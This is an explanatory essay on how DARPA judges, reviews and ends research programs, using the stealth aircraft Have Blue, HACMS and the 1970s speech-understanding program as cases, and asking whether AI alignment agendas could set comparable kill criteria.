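# How DARPA judges and ends research programs, and whether AI alignment agendas could have kill criteria

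## How DARPA starts, runs and ends a program

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds risky research with possible military uses. It is part of the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. President Eisenhower created the agency in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Its funding helped produce the internet, stealth aircraft and small GPS receivers. DARPA has no laboratories of its own. It hires companies, universities and government laboratories to do the research, and calls them performers.

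The agency organizes this work into programs, each a set of projects with one stated goal, one manager and a fixed term. Each project is the work of a single funded team. DARPA ends some programs early, or drops teams from them, when the results are disappointing.

AI research could in principle work the same way. An alignment agenda is a years-long line of research that aims to make AI systems act as intended. Researchers don't have to give their agenda an end date or a kill criterion. A kill criterion is an advance agreement on what result, threshold and date will end or cut the work, and on which named person decides.

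### A small agency with temporary managers

According to DARPA, its budget for fiscal 2026 was $4.322 billion, and the president has requested $5.039 billion for 2027. A small staff manages this money. In 2016 DARPA reported about 220 government employees, including nearly 100 program managers, who together oversaw about 250 programs. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) also put the number of program managers at 100. That year's budget was $3.5 billion, or an average of about $35 million per manager.

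These managers come from universities, companies and other parts of government. They typically serve less than five years, according to DARPA's *Program Managers*. The computer scientist Kathleen Fisher (2021) writes in *Serving as a DARPA PM* that the maximum is six years and that every manager's badge has an expiration date. About a quarter of the managers leave each year.

*Innovation at DARPA* (DARPA, 2016), the agency's own account of its methods, credits this turnover with much of the agency's success. People with a fixed departure date work with more urgency, and Fisher points out that they have no time to build an empire. Veterans may also cite an old failure as proof that something is impossible, years after new materials or faster computers have made it possible. However, the Congressional Research Service cites critics who warn that an agency that forgets its past work may pay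 for the same work twice.

### From pitch to final test

Fisher's own program is an example of this sequence. She came to DARPA from Tufts University in 2011 and proposed High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a program to build software that attackers could not break into. It would use formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that software meets its specification. The conventional view at the time was that such proofs worked only on toy problems. DARPA gave HACMS $80 million over four and a half years.

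A new manager's first job is to turn an idea like this into a program that the agency will fund, which takes weeks or months of talking to specialists and possible users. DARPA's *Structured for innovation* explains that every program begins with answers to the eight Heilmeier questions, one of which is what midterm and final "exams" will show success. The manager presents the case to the leaders of their technical office, one of six covering different fields, and then to the Tech Council, which consists of all the office heads and the agency's leadership. Fisher describes thirty minutes of presentation and thirty of questions. The director and deputy director then decide without a council vote, because DARPA thinks that committees tend to choose whatever offends nobody.

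After approval, the manager writes a public call for proposals (a "broad agency announcement") and usually holds a day of briefings for interested teams. A committee of government experts helps judge the proposals against criteria in the call. The manager picks the teams and the office's leadership approves the choice, according to Joshua Elliott, a DARPA manager from 2017 to 2023, in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*.

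DARPA often hires several teams at once. Windham (2019), in *Some Questions about the DARPA Model*, gives two reasons. If nobody knows which technical approach will work, the agency can pay for rival approaches and compare them. Or the goal may need several parts, such as a sensor, a processor and the software to run them, with a different team on each. If a rival team does badly, the manager can drop it and continue with the others, whose results are evidence that the fault lay with the approach rather than the goal. But if the team is building a necessary part, no other team is working on that part, so dropping it can make the whole program fail.

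Some programs also pay a separate team to do the testing. Elliott's program on AI that could coach small human teams, Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams, had one group of performers building the AI and another studying human psychology. One other team built the virtual environment, designed the experiments and ran the evaluations, so the AI builders did not evaluate their own work.

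HACMS used a different safeguard. According to *The HACMS program* (2017), its researchers worked on pairs of vehicles. Each pair had an open experimental vehicle that every team could study and a restricted one, closer to military use, that only teams with ties to its maker could access. Teams developed their tools on the open vehicle before specialists took them to the restricted one. The program also explicitly assumed an attacker who could not physically reach the vehicle but knew everything about it, including its source code.

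The final test, in 2017, followed from that description. A professional team of hackers attacked a Boeing helicopter's computers in flight, with two test pilots aboard. The hackers started with full control of one partition of the mission computer but failed to break out of it, which they had to do to disrupt the flight. In 2021 DARPA invited anyone at the DEF CON hacking conference to try to break wirelessly into the program's open-source quadcopter, and no one succeeded. These results are strong evidence for HACMS's claim, which assumed that the hardware was sound and excluded physical attacks.

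Between the kickoff and a final test of this kind, the manager supervises closely. Elliott held working-group calls five times a week and brought everyone together, sometimes 200 people, every six months. He and his colleagues also spent whole days at performers' sites going through the details. Fisher says she looked for teams that needed money or help, and for approaches that had seemed promising but were no longer worth pursuing.

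The manager sets milestones before the work starts, and DARPA judges contracts against them. Some targets are numerical. In 2016, DARPA called for an experimental spaceplane with a booster that could carry more than 900 pounds to orbit ten times in ten days. The 1994 contract for the first phase of Global Hawk, an uncrewed aircraft, had a two-page description of what the aircraft should do, including reaching 60,000 feet and staying up for 24 hours. Its one firm requirement was a price of no more than $10 million per aircraft, and the contractor could choose how to meet it.

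Larger programs usually proceed in phases, each with its own targets. A go/no-go review is held at the end of a phase to decide whether the work has met them and may continue. DARPA's directors have disagreed about how often to hold these reviews and how strictly to apply them. According to Windham, some would not hold a team to its original milestones if these proved unrealistic, while others made managers get formal approval for any change.

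### How programs end

Many programs end because their time is up, whether or not they have met their goals. Programs last three to five years on average, according to DARPA's *Our Research*, while a chapter in *The DARPA Model* (2019) gives four to six. DARPA then moves the money to other priorities. If the results look good, it may start a follow-on, a new program that continues the work. The results may also pass to a military service or a company, which DARPA calls transition. Global Hawk, for example, went to the Air Force after seven years.

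A program can also stop between phases, when DARPA declines to fund the next one. This is easier than breaking a contract because the government commits only to a first stretch of work, the base period, and prices later stretches as options, which it may buy but does not have to. A question-and-answer document from DARPA (2026) shows that the budget spreadsheet for small firms has separate sheets for the base period and the options. The research therefore stops at the end of a phase unless someone acts to continue it.

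In the middle of a phase, by contrast, work continues unless an official stops it. The government then has to complete some paperwork and settle with the performer over costs already incurred, and the performer has good reason to argue. DARPA does stop work this way. Pamela Melroy, then deputy director of its Tactical Technology Office, described cutting a contract back to the work already done plus a final report. "I've never seen a place as willing to stop funding," she told people recording the agency's history in 2016.

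Dropping a single performer is a smaller step that lets the program continue. Elliott did something similar in one of his programs. He had spent $10 million to $12 million over four years on older language-processing software that extracted causal relationships from text. When large language models arrived, he replaced it with a fine-tuned model, which did as well on the first attempt and in some cases much better. Elliott considers this his own technical failure because he had not foreseen how fast the field would move.

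Sometimes the agency cancels a program's main work. Airborne Launch Assist Space Access (ALASA) aimed to put small satellites into orbit cheaply, using a rocket launched from an ordinary aircraft at high altitude. The rocket would burn a premixed propellant of nitrous oxide and acetylene, which would have made the engine smaller and cheaper. Tests showed that the mixture was dangerously volatile, and DARPA ended development of the rocket at the end of 2015. The decision also took into account that commercial launch companies were lowering the price of reaching orbit on their own. A milestone written at the start could well have covered the propellant, but it is harder to see how one would have covered the competitors, or the language models that overtook Elliott's software.

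A director can also end a program for reasons that have little to do with test results. During the Vietnam War, the agency paid for a "mechanical elephant" to carry loads through the jungle. According to the Congressional Research Service, the director, Eberhardt Rechtin, called it a "damn fool" project and ended it before Congress could notice.

Congress can end a program by withholding money. In early 2003, after objections over privacy, it restricted funds for Total Information Awareness, a DARPA program to find terrorists by searching a very large database of personal information. Later that year, it withdrew the program's funding.

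### Who can stop a program

The program manager has the most say in practice, seeing the results first and recommending what to do. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the head of the technical office and the DARPA director must both agree before a project starts or stops. Windham describes the same two levels of approval for starting a program, and adds that DARPA formally reviews all its programs every year. DARPA has no separate evaluation office, so the people who judge a program are mostly the ones who chose it.

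Officials above the director can intervene but have seldom tried to manage the details. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said at a May 2026 Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026), that DARPA and several other innovation offices are now grouped under his leadership. He said one purpose was to reduce duplication. A program could conflict with that aim even if it met all its targets.

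A manager who stops a piece of work mostly gains money and attention that can go to a better team or a new idea. By DARPA's own account, failure there carries little disgrace. In 2010 and 2011 the agency flew an experimental glider, the Hypersonic Technology Vehicle 2, at about twenty times the speed of sound. Both flights ended after some nine minutes of a planned thirty. DARPA nevertheless named Chris Schulz, who ran the program, its Program Manager of the Year for 2011.

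A manager who cancels a program loses time. By Fisher's estimate, a new manager needs roughly one to six months to win approval for a first program, and then has to write the call, choose teams and sign contracts. HACMS ran for longer than Fisher stayed at DARPA. A manager who cancels a program of that length after two years may be able to start another but is unlikely to see it finish. The short term that makes managers hurry therefore also gives them a reason to change their own program's plan rather than cancel it.

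A new manager inherits programs and decides whether and how to continue them. DARPA presents this as a strength because newcomers have no loyalty to the old ideas or teams and feel free to cut programs. This probably reduces missed stops, where a funder keeps paying for work that will fail. It may also produce false stops, where a funder ends work that would have succeeded, because a newcomer with their own ideas has little to lose by ending someone else's program. HACMS continued under a new manager after Fisher left, and the helicopter test took place about three years after her departure.

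Nearly all of this testimony comes from DARPA or people who worked there, and it is hard to check. In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) wrote that they knew of only two academic researchers who had ever gained access to the agency's internal archives, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman. Melroy's remark about willingness to stop funding is an insider's impression, with no count to support it.

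### How a peer-reviewed grant differs

Most public funding for academic research works differently. At the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic science outside medicine, program managers generally inherit existing programs. They must send proposals to panels of outside experts, and they choose mainly by the panels' rankings. Once the grant is paid, the researchers run the project as they see fit. Reviewers look at what the researchers did with that grant when they apply for the next one, so a project that is making no progress can continue until its money runs out.

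DARPA keeps control of a project after awarding the money. Azoulay and colleagues regard this as the feature that sets DARPA and its imitators apart from other public grant-makers, and they connect it to how these agencies choose projects. Panels that average many opinions tend to favor proposals that nobody strongly dislikes, and research on peer review has found a bias against novelty. A manager who can overrule the reviewers will pick riskier work. At ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency on the DARPA model, roughly half of the projects chosen between 2009 and 2015 would not have been funded if the agency had simply ranked proposals by review score. A funder that takes such risks needs a way to stop projects that are failing. Azoulay and colleagues therefore propose that an agency would do worse if it copied only the freedom to choose projects or only the power to stop them, though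 nobody had yet tested this.

Academic researchers have a serious objection to the arrangement because they value control over their own direction and may explore less without it. Azoulay and colleagues answer that the manager does the exploring instead, by designing the program, choosing the teams and changing course along the way. If so, the program depends heavily on hiring the right managers. Stefanie Tompkins, then director of DARPA's Defense Sciences Office, said in 2016 that about 30 percent of new hires turn out to be "amazing" and that nobody can tell in advance which ones.

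Azoulay and colleagues would also limit the method to research with quantifiable goals and intermediate goals that a manager can track. They think the National Institutes of Health's BRAIN Initiative is probably a poor fit, because it aims to transform scientists' understanding of the human brain and there is no practical way to measure that understanding. Alignment researchers who aim to reduce a particular behavior in AI systems can at least count how often it occurs, but those who aim to understand what goes on inside a model have much the same problem as the brain scientists.

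## The Heilmeier questions, applied to the first stealth aircraft

George Heilmeier was an electrical engineer who helped invent the liquid crystal display at the electronics company RCA in the 1960s. He left RCA when it was slow to develop the display, became a research official at the Pentagon, and ran DARPA from about the start of 1975 to the end of 1977. The eight Heilmeier questions date from those three years.

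### Where the questions came from

DARPA commits money through a DARPA order, which the director has to sign. Heilmeier told an interviewer for DARPA (2007) that some of his predecessors had stopped reading these orders. He read every one, wrote comments on it and sent it back. If the sender complained that Heilmeier didn't understand the work, Heilmeier walked to the sender's office to talk about it.

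Heilmeier also met researchers who thought they didn't have to explain their results to him. One visitor told him that his job was "just to get the money to us" and that he shouldn't be asking questions. Heilmeier told such people that DARPA funded ideas, not universities. He had a longer dispute of this kind with the artificial intelligence laboratories.

By Heilmeier's account, the questions grew out of arguments inside the agency. He and his staff criticized each other's projects and agreed on a standard list, which they called the catechism. Tony Tether, who worked at DARPA in the early 1980s and later directed it, remembers hearing a less friendly story from Heilmeier. In a conversation published by OODA Loop, a technology and security site, Tether says the computer office brought Heilmeier orders and told him to just sign them. He refused, the office ran short of money, and its staff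 finally asked him what he wanted. He wrote the questions in response, and Tether says "they hated him for it."

Accounts differ on how much the staff contributed to the list. Managers answered the questions because Heilmeier had to approve their funding, and those with poor answers got no money. The questions therefore mattered most before a program began, when DARPA had spent little and would lose little by refusing.

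### What the eight questions ask

The current list is on DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* page. In paraphrase, the questions and their uses are:

1. What are you trying to do, in words an outsider would understand? A manager who needs jargon to answer may not have a definite goal.
2. How do people do this today, and what holds them back? Some proposals turn out to solve a problem that someone else has already solved.
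3. What is new in your approach, and why should it work? If others have failed for decades, the manager has to name something that has changed.
4. Who cares, and what difference would success make? This catches work that could succeed technically and then find no user.
5. What are the risks? A manager who can't think of any has either not looked or picked something too easy for DARPA.
6. How much will it cost?
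7. How long will it take? Along with the cost, the answer shows whether the goal fits the money and the term available.
8. What are the midterm and final exams? A manager with no answer has a goal so loose that no result would count as failure.

Heilmeier gave a slightly more demanding version in 2007. He asked what difference the work would make to national security, assuming it succeeded "beyond your wildest dreams". He also asked whether the manager had a plan to reduce the risks, a question the current list leaves out. That is a loss because a plan commits the manager to doing something about the risks rather than just listing them, and often to testing the most doubtful part first.

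The number of questions differs in other versions. Worcester Polytechnic Institute's *Heilmeier's Catechism* has seven because it combines cost and time. *George H. Heilmeier*, a memorial tribute by Cheung and Howell (2017), lists nine because it separates "Who cares?" from what difference success would make. Both versions cover payoffs as well as risks, but otherwise the content is the same.

Heilmeier had a rough measure of how much difference his own favorite programs had to make. He told James Schlesinger, then secretary of defense, that DARPA would concentrate on six "silver bullets", one of which was an "invisible" airplane. Each had to let the military do something it couldn't do before, give about ten times the performance for the same price, or give the same capability for less money.

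### The answers for Have Blue

The Have Blue program built two small test versions of the first stealth aircraft. Later histories give enough detail to work out answers to all eight Heilmeier questions for the program, though with the benefit of hindsight. It is also a flattering example, because stealth is one of DARPA's most famous successes. Cheney and Van Atta (2019), in *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, warn that DARPA publicizes its successes more than its failures.

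Heilmeier used "invisible" to mean that radar would have great difficulty finding and tracking the aircraft. The goal is clear and plainly worded, but nobody can test it without knowing how difficult detection must be. According to DARPA's *Stealth*, the agency therefore asked five aircraft companies how small an aircraft's radar signature would have to be for it to escape detection at a useful range, and whether they could build such an aircraft. The signature is usually measured by the radar cross-section, which describes how strongly an object reflects radar back toward the receiver.

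McDonnell Douglas was the first to propose suitable thresholds. Hughes, a company with radar expertise, confirmed them, and DARPA adopted them as the program's goals. McDonnell Douglas then failed to design an aircraft that met them. This is mildly reassuring about the thresholds, since the company evidently had not set them to suit its own design.

Before stealth, attacking aircraft relied on many support aircraft to get past air defenses. *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Cook and colleagues, 2003) describes a 1972 raid on a bridge in Vietnam in which 16 aircraft carried the bombs and another 27 dropped chaff to confuse radar, jammed the enemy's electronics and attacked the radars that guided its missiles. Even this didn't always work against modern defenses. In the 1973 Middle East war, Israel lost more than 100 combat aircraft in 18 days, although it had good pilots flying some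 of the best American planes.

The new idea from Heilmeier's team was to make the aircraft's radar cross-section as small as possible and accept whatever aerodynamic performance was left. Designers had given earlier reconnaissance aircraft some stealth features, but only where these did little harm to performance. The new approach produced an unstable aircraft that needed a computerized control system to fly at all.

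There was also a reason to think this could work in 1975 when it hadn't before. Denys Overholser, a Lockheed engineer, came across a Soviet physics paper that the US Air Force had recently translated. It showed how to calculate the radar reflections from certain simple shapes. Overholser realized that if an aircraft consisted entirely of such shapes, a computer could add up the reflections and predict the whole aircraft's radar cross-section. Lockheed had a working program, ECHO 1, in less than six weeks. The early version could calculate only in two dimensions, so Lockheed designed an aircraft made of flat panels. DARPA had not invited Lockheed to compete, because it didn't know about Lockheed's secret stealth work for the CIA. Heilmeier let the company join late, on a one-dollar contract.

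Schlesinger cared about the project and would phone to ask how the invisible airplane was going. The Air Force, which would have to buy any production version, had little interest. It expected an aircraft that was slow, hard to maneuver and limited to flying at night, and it had other projects to protect, including what became the F-16 fighter. Heilmeier refused to go ahead without the Air Force's support. He went to see its chief of staff, General David Jones, and the general who had told him that DARPA would never build this plane was also in the office. Jones heard the briefing and told that general to help. Van Atta and colleagues add that the Pentagon's research director, Malcolm Currie, helped arrange the deal, under which the money would not come out of existing Air Force programs.

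The main technical risk was that the shape would not hide the aircraft, and the team tried not to add other risks. "We didn't invent things that didn't need to be invented," Heilmeier said. Lockheed used the F-16's flight control system instead of designing a new one for such an odd aircraft. The two test aircraft had no weapons or other mission equipment, no pressurized cockpit and no way to refuel in the air. Each was about a quarter of the size of the eventual fighter. Only the second had radar-absorbing coatings, so the team could use the first to test whether the design would fly.

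Borrowing parts also saved time. Heilmeier wanted the aircraft flying within two years, which ruled out reinventing anything. AirVectors, an aviation history site, reports that DARPA and the Air Force provided $32.6 million for the two aircraft and that Lockheed had to add $10.4 million of its own. The total of $43 million was a lot for a DARPA program at the time.

### The two exams

The midterm exam was a contest on a radar range. DARPA gave Lockheed and Northrop four-month contracts that would end with tests of their models and the choice of one company to build the aircraft. In March 1976, Lockheed's model went to the White Sands range in New Mexico. Ponder's Air Force article, *December 1st is an historic day for "stealth" fighters*, describes it as black, wooden, 38 feet long and nicknamed the "Hopeless Diamond". AirVectors reports that one radar operator thought the model had fallen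 off its pole, and that bird droppings raised its radar cross-section by half, so someone had to keep cleaning it.

Both companies met the objectives, but Lockheed's design had a tenth of the radar cross-section of Northrop's, and in April 1976 Lockheed alone won the contract to build the aircraft. Cheney and Van Atta say that Lockheed's record of finishing difficult secret projects on schedule also counted. DARPA urged Northrop to keep its team together anyway and soon paid it for design studies of a stealthy surveillance aircraft. Those studies led to a second demonstrator, Tacit Blue, which supplied data and technology for the B-2 bomber. If DARPA had treated losing the contest as failing the exam, it might have broken up a team that was about to do very useful work.

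Have Blue first flew on December 1, 1977, at Groom Lake in Nevada, while Heilmeier watched from the end of the runway. Maddock's anniversary article, *DARPA's Stealth Revolution*, gives the date as April 1977, which is almost certainly wrong. Van Atta and colleagues put the flight 20 months after the contract award, which leads to December. Heilmeier's successor, Robert Fossum, also told DARPA (2007) in an interview that Heilmeier had decided in August 1977 to leave for industry but wanted to still be director for a "certain technical event" that December. Counting from the contract award, Have Blue beat its two-year target by four months.

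It is tempting to call this flight the final exam, and Heilmeier remembered it as the moment his small group made aviation history. But it could only be the beginning of one. Ponder lists three objectives for the flights:

- to confirm in the air the low signatures that the program had identified
- to show acceptable flying qualities and performance
- to show that the computer models could predict how detectable a flying aircraft would be

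People could learn something about the second objective from the first flight of an aircraft without its radar-absorbing coatings, but very little about the others. Testing those required many more flights and the second aircraft.

Both aircraft crashed. The first had landing gear trouble on May 4, 1978, and its pilot, Bill Park, ejected and was too badly hurt to fly again. The second had engine and hydraulic failures a little over a year later, and its pilot also ejected. By then only two or three planned flights remained, and the program had achieved all its objectives, according to Ponder. The objectives made it possible to see that the program had already learned nearly everything it set out to learn. Without them, the loss of both prototypes might reasonably have been called a failure.

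According to Maddock, the Air Force gave Lockheed the contract to develop the full-size F-117 in November 1978, while the second test aircraft was still flying. The first F-117A arrived in 1981, and the Air Force had deployed 59 by 1990. They flew against Soviet-made air defenses in the 1991 Gulf War, with great success.

### No question about failing

The list requires a manager to name the exams, but none of its questions covers what DARPA will do if the program fails one, so it contains no kill criterion. For Have Blue, a kill criterion might have read: "If neither model meets the radar thresholds by the end of the four-month contracts, the director will not pay for a flying aircraft." DARPA already had the thresholds, the test, the date and a director whose signature released the money. It had also said that if the test succeeded, one company would go on to build the aircraft. But the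 history by Van Atta and colleagues records no agreement about what would happen if both companies missed the thresholds.

Heilmeier did have one condition for stopping, which was a refusal from the Air Force. Before he went to see Jones, he had told himself that "if the Chief says no, that's it." One general could therefore have ended the program before anyone flew the aircraft. Robert Moore, who ran the DARPA office responsible for Have Blue, thought this was a mistake. He said in 2001 that DARPA should have been ready to proceed alone, because the Air Force would have had to change its mind once a plane flew past a radar undetected. Heilmeier had a sensible reason for his condition, since only the Air Force could turn the demonstrator into a weapon, but Moore seems to have the better argument. The Air Force doubted, in part, whether stealth was worth the loss in performance, and a demonstration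 was the best way to find out, so a refusal from Jones would probably have ended the program wrongly.

A written rule that covered only the radar tests would have made no difference to Have Blue, because the program passed them. A broader rule might have done harm. The designers had tilted the aircraft's tails inward, partly to hide the hot exhaust from infrared sensors, but the tails reflected the heat toward the ground and made the aircraft easier to detect from below. The program was supposed to confirm low signatures of four kinds, so a strict judge could have marked this as a miss. Lockheed corrected this on the F-117 by tilting the tails outward. Anyone who writes a kill criterion has to decide beforehand which misses are fatal and which an engineer can fix in the next version, and in 1975 it may not have been obvious which kind this was.

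Heilmeier saw the questions more as a way to change projects than to end them. When the interviewer asked how many projects survived them, he said he didn't really remember, and that a better question was how many had changed because of the discussions. This makes sense for a proposal, because if a manager can't say what the final exam is, asking them to think of one is more useful than rejecting the idea.

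It works less well once a program is funded, because a manager can nearly always change a struggling program instead of stopping it. Heilmeier's own example of a project that went too far shows how hard it is to call a program a failure. The project was meant to produce command systems that would answer an officer's question by searching many databases. He admitted that this work "didn't deliver on my watch", but then described today's search engines as what he had wanted. DARPA's work may have contributed to them, but a program can hardly fail if it can be credited with a result that came 20 years later, largely through other people's work. Fossum was blunter, saying that some of the programs he oversaw ended because of technical failure and that this was "a good thing".

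### Proposals to change the list

People who have worked at DARPA and its imitators have suggested several new questions on an online forum that the Learning Agency runs for them. *Does The Heilmeier Catechism Need A 2.0*, also from the Learning Agency, collects these suggestions, none of which would add a stopping rule.

Most of the added questions deal with harm or with who benefits. Jason Matheny, as director of IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart of DARPA, added a question about how others might misuse or misperceive a program and how to prevent it. ARPA-H, the health counterpart, adopted this question and also asks how a program will make its results accessible to everyone. Russell Shilling, a former DARPA program officer who now advises on education research, wants managers to consider students' privacy and whether a solution will work for many different kinds of students.

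Vincent Sabio, another former DARPA manager, would ask what problem the program is meant to solve. He points out that a team can reach its stated goal without addressing the original problem. An exam based only on the goal wouldn't detect this, so his question could improve the exams, though it doesn't help decide what to do with the results.

Some former managers want to keep the list flexible. Joshua Elliott calls it a "dynamic tool, not a static product", meant to make people think and revise. Christian Macedonia would let a manager argue that a program should be exempt from the questions. An exemption might protect an unusual idea at the proposal stage, but the program might then have no exams to show when it had failed. Adam Russell, a former acting deputy director of ARPA-H, takes a middle position, that agencies should be free to add questions but should stick to the list once they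 have chosen it.

John Garofolo ran a program at IARPA and later revised the questions for a laboratory at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. His suggestion is the most relevant to stopping programs: he added a question about what would happen if nobody pursued the idea. Garofolo uses it to judge urgency before work starts, but it would be just as useful at a review halfway through, because the answer estimates how much would be lost by wrongly stopping. If another company or agency would soon do the same work anyway, a funder can reasonably stop on fairly weak evidence. In 1975 no military service was seriously trying to build a stealthy combat aircraft, so stopping Have Blue would have been a large loss.

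## Speech Understanding Research: a program that passed its test and was not renewed

When Heilmeier became director of DARPA, he inherited Speech Understanding Research, a program that already had set performance targets. It ran from 1971 to 1976 and aimed to build a computer system that could understand connected speech, meaning whole sentences spoken without pauses between the words. In September 1976, a system called Harpy met targets that researchers had written five years earlier. DARPA still turned down the follow-on that the program's leaders proposed, and some of the teams stopped working on speech.

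### The 1971 targets

Speech recognition had a poor reputation when the program began. According to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, John Pierce of Bell Labs published a letter in 1969 that compared the field's appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. Allen Newell, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said in *An Interview with Allen Newell* (1991) that Pierce killed speech recognition at Bell Labs and more or less everywhere else. Some researchers who had lost their funding wanted DARPA to revive the field. Larry Roberts, who ran the agency's computing office, thought the program was too big to start unless someone told him it was a good idea, so he asked Newell to chair a study group.

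The group considered a 10,000-word system that would work over the telephone by 1973. It concluded that three years was not enough, and that five years would give a reasonable chance of meeting an easier set of targets. Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, and KubeDojo give the main ones. The system had to:

- accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers, in a quiet room with a good microphone and only slight tuning for each speaker
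- handle 1,000 words, with an artificial grammar and a constrained task
- make semantic errors in less than 10 percent of sentences
- run in a few times real time on a computer that executes 100 million instructions per second (100 MIPS)
- do all this by 1976

A semantic error is a mistake that changes what the computer does. If the system misrecognizes a word in a request for a list of documents but still sends the right query to the database, it has made no semantic error. The speed target was set for a much faster computer than the teams had. This was sensible because it let them work on understanding speech without waiting for better hardware. A few times real time at 100 million instructions per second (MIPS) is roughly 300 million instructions for each second of speech, and a team could count instructions on any machine it owned.

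A steering committee ran the program. It included the head of every project and some "public members" who had no project of their own. Halfway through, the committee visited every site and chose which systems should continue, a process Newell described as "We killed our friends." The public members cast the final votes, and DARPA's program managers then stopped funding the systems that lost.

Newell chaired the committee for most of the program and counted as a public member, although he worked at the same university as Raj Reddy, whose group built Harpy. He admitted that this was a little inconsistent. The inconsistency matters less because the final results were not close.

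DARPA later copied the arrangement for a program on automatic programming (software that writes software). Newell says the copy failed, partly because the researchers already had their own projects and saw the program as a way to keep funding them. Most of the speech researchers had no other speech project to go back to, so they had good reason to care about the shared goal.

### How Harpy passed

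At the end of the five years, the committee visited the sites again and watched each system run. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, reproduces the results for four systems. Carnegie Mellon built Harpy and Hearsay-II. The research company Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) built HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), and the System Development Corporation (SDC) built the fourth.

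| | 1971 target | Harpy | Hearsay-II | HWIM | SDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sentences | – | 184 | 22 | 124 | 54 |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 | 1,011 | 1,011 | 1,097 | 1,000 |
| Branching factor | none set | 33 | 33 and 46 | 196 | 105 |
| Semantic error | under 10% | 5% | 9% and 26% | 56% | 76% |
| Million instructions per second of speech | about 300 | 28 | 85 | 500 | 92 |

Harpy was tested on retrieving documents for three men and two women. Its semantic error rate was half the limit, and it used less than a tenth of the permitted computing. The steering committee's summary, *Speech understanding systems* (1977), gives Harpy's sentence accuracy as 91 percent, so Harpy got the meaning of some sentences right despite misrecognizing words in them. Reddy called the program one of the few cases in AI where a five-year prediction came true on time and within budget.

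Harpy was fast because most of the computation happened before anyone spoke. A separate program took 13 hours to compile a single network of 15,000 nodes from the grammar, the pronunciations of each word and the ways neighboring words run together. Every path through the network was a permitted sentence. As the speech came in, Harpy used beam search, keeping only the paths that scored close to the best one so far, so it typically had to check only about 3 percent of the nodes.

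Even so, Harpy was far from practical. Carnegie Mellon's computer ran at about a third of a million instructions per second, so according to KubeDojo, Harpy took about 80 seconds to process each second of speech, at an estimated cost of five dollars per sentence.

It is less clear whether Hearsay-II passed. Newell recalled in 1991 that both Carnegie Mellon systems had met the specifications. Erman and colleagues, who built Hearsay-II, wrote that it came close and that only Harpy clearly met them. Their account is more believable, because Hearsay-II's 9 percent error rate comes from two mistakes in 22 sentences, and a third mistake would have put it over the limit. One man spoke all 22 sentences, while the specifications called for "many speakers".

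Hearsay-II had been the Carnegie Mellon group's main effort for three years. It used separate programs for sounds, words, grammar and so on, which posted guesses to a shared "blackboard" and built on each other's. Harpy, the system that passed, was a much simpler design that arrived late. If the committee had picked one approach at the halfway point, it would probably have picked Hearsay-II and might never have seen Harpy.

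### What the targets left open

The targets fixed the size of the vocabulary but not the grammar's branching factor, which is the average number of those words that could come next at a given point in a sentence. Erman and colleagues give a seven-word toy grammar that allows sentences such as "please help me" and "please show us everything". The system never has to choose between more than two words at any point. For example, after "please" the next word must be "help" or "show", and after "show" it must be "me" or "us".

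The task for a 1,000-word system can therefore be easy or very hard. Harpy's grammar had a branching factor of 33, and HWIM's travel-planning grammar had one of 196. If every step offered exactly that many choices, Harpy's grammar would allow about 43 billion seven-word sentences, and HWIM's about 260,000 times as many.

Hearsay-II shows how much the choice of grammar matters, because its builders ran it with two grammars and the same 1,011 words. Reddy reports tests on about 100 utterances from the system's own training data. Hearsay-II got about 16 percent of sentences wrong with the simple grammar that Harpy also used, and about 42 percent wrong with a richer one. Semantic errors rose less, from 16 to 26 percent, but that is still well over the limit. The richer grammar raised the branching factor only from 33 to 46, and the 1971 targets did not require it.

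Harpy's pass was broadly fair, since the study group had openly asked for an artificial grammar and a constrained task, and Harpy beat Hearsay-II on the same task with the same test data. But the pass was evidence only about requests that fitted a narrow grammar. Harpy always looked for the permitted sentence that best matched the sound, so it had no good way to handle a request phrased outside that grammar. We also can't tell from the results whether Harpy was a better recognizer than HWIM, which faced a harder grammar and had no tuning to individual speakers, while Harpy got 20 training sentences from each of its speakers.

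The phrase "many speakers" was also open to interpretation, and the committee accepted five, after the system was tuned. In a separate test on spoken digits, Reddy found that Harpy's word error rate rose from 2 percent to 7 percent when it used one set of sound templates for 20 people, ten of them new to it. Over telephone lines, the rate was as high as 11 percent.

The study group could have closed the largest gap by setting a minimum branching factor, but that would not have fully determined how hard the task was. In another Hearsay-II experiment, the semantic error rate was 11.8 percent on test sentences with an average of 36 possible next words, but 20.6 percent on sentences from a different grammar with an average of only 17 or 27. Erman and colleagues suggest that the first grammar had most of its choices in a few places and was otherwise easy.

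IBM researchers introduced perplexity, a better measure of difficulty, in 1977. It reflects how many words could plausibly come next and how likely each one is. According to KubeDojo, the researchers called vocabulary size alone "practically useless" as a measure of difficulty. The 1971 targets came six years before perplexity, so it would be unfair to blame the people who wrote them for leaving it out.

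### What DARPA stopped, and when

According to a common account, the program ended in 1974, when DARPA cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year. In this account, DARPA had expected a system that could take spoken commands from a pilot and felt misled when it got one that understood words only in a particular order.

The contracts don't fit this story. BBN's quarterly progress report *Speech Understanding Systems* shows that a new one-year contract worth $1,041,261 began on October 30, 1974, and a later BBN report shows that an extension to October 29, 1976 was being prepared. Carnegie Mellon continued developing Hearsay-II until the end of 1976. The grievance is also odd, because the 1971 targets specified a quiet room and an artificial grammar, conditions very unlike those in a cockpit. This is only a guess, but DARPA may have cut one contract in 1974, perhaps after the committee's halfway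 review, and people may later have confused this with the end of the whole program.

DARPA refused to fund a second program. Before the first program ended, its steering committee wrote a proposal for five more years of work. Newell says the budget contained money for it, though somewhat less than the first program had received. The money then disappeared. Newell didn't think this reflected on the results, which he called "an absolutely fabulous success technically speaking".

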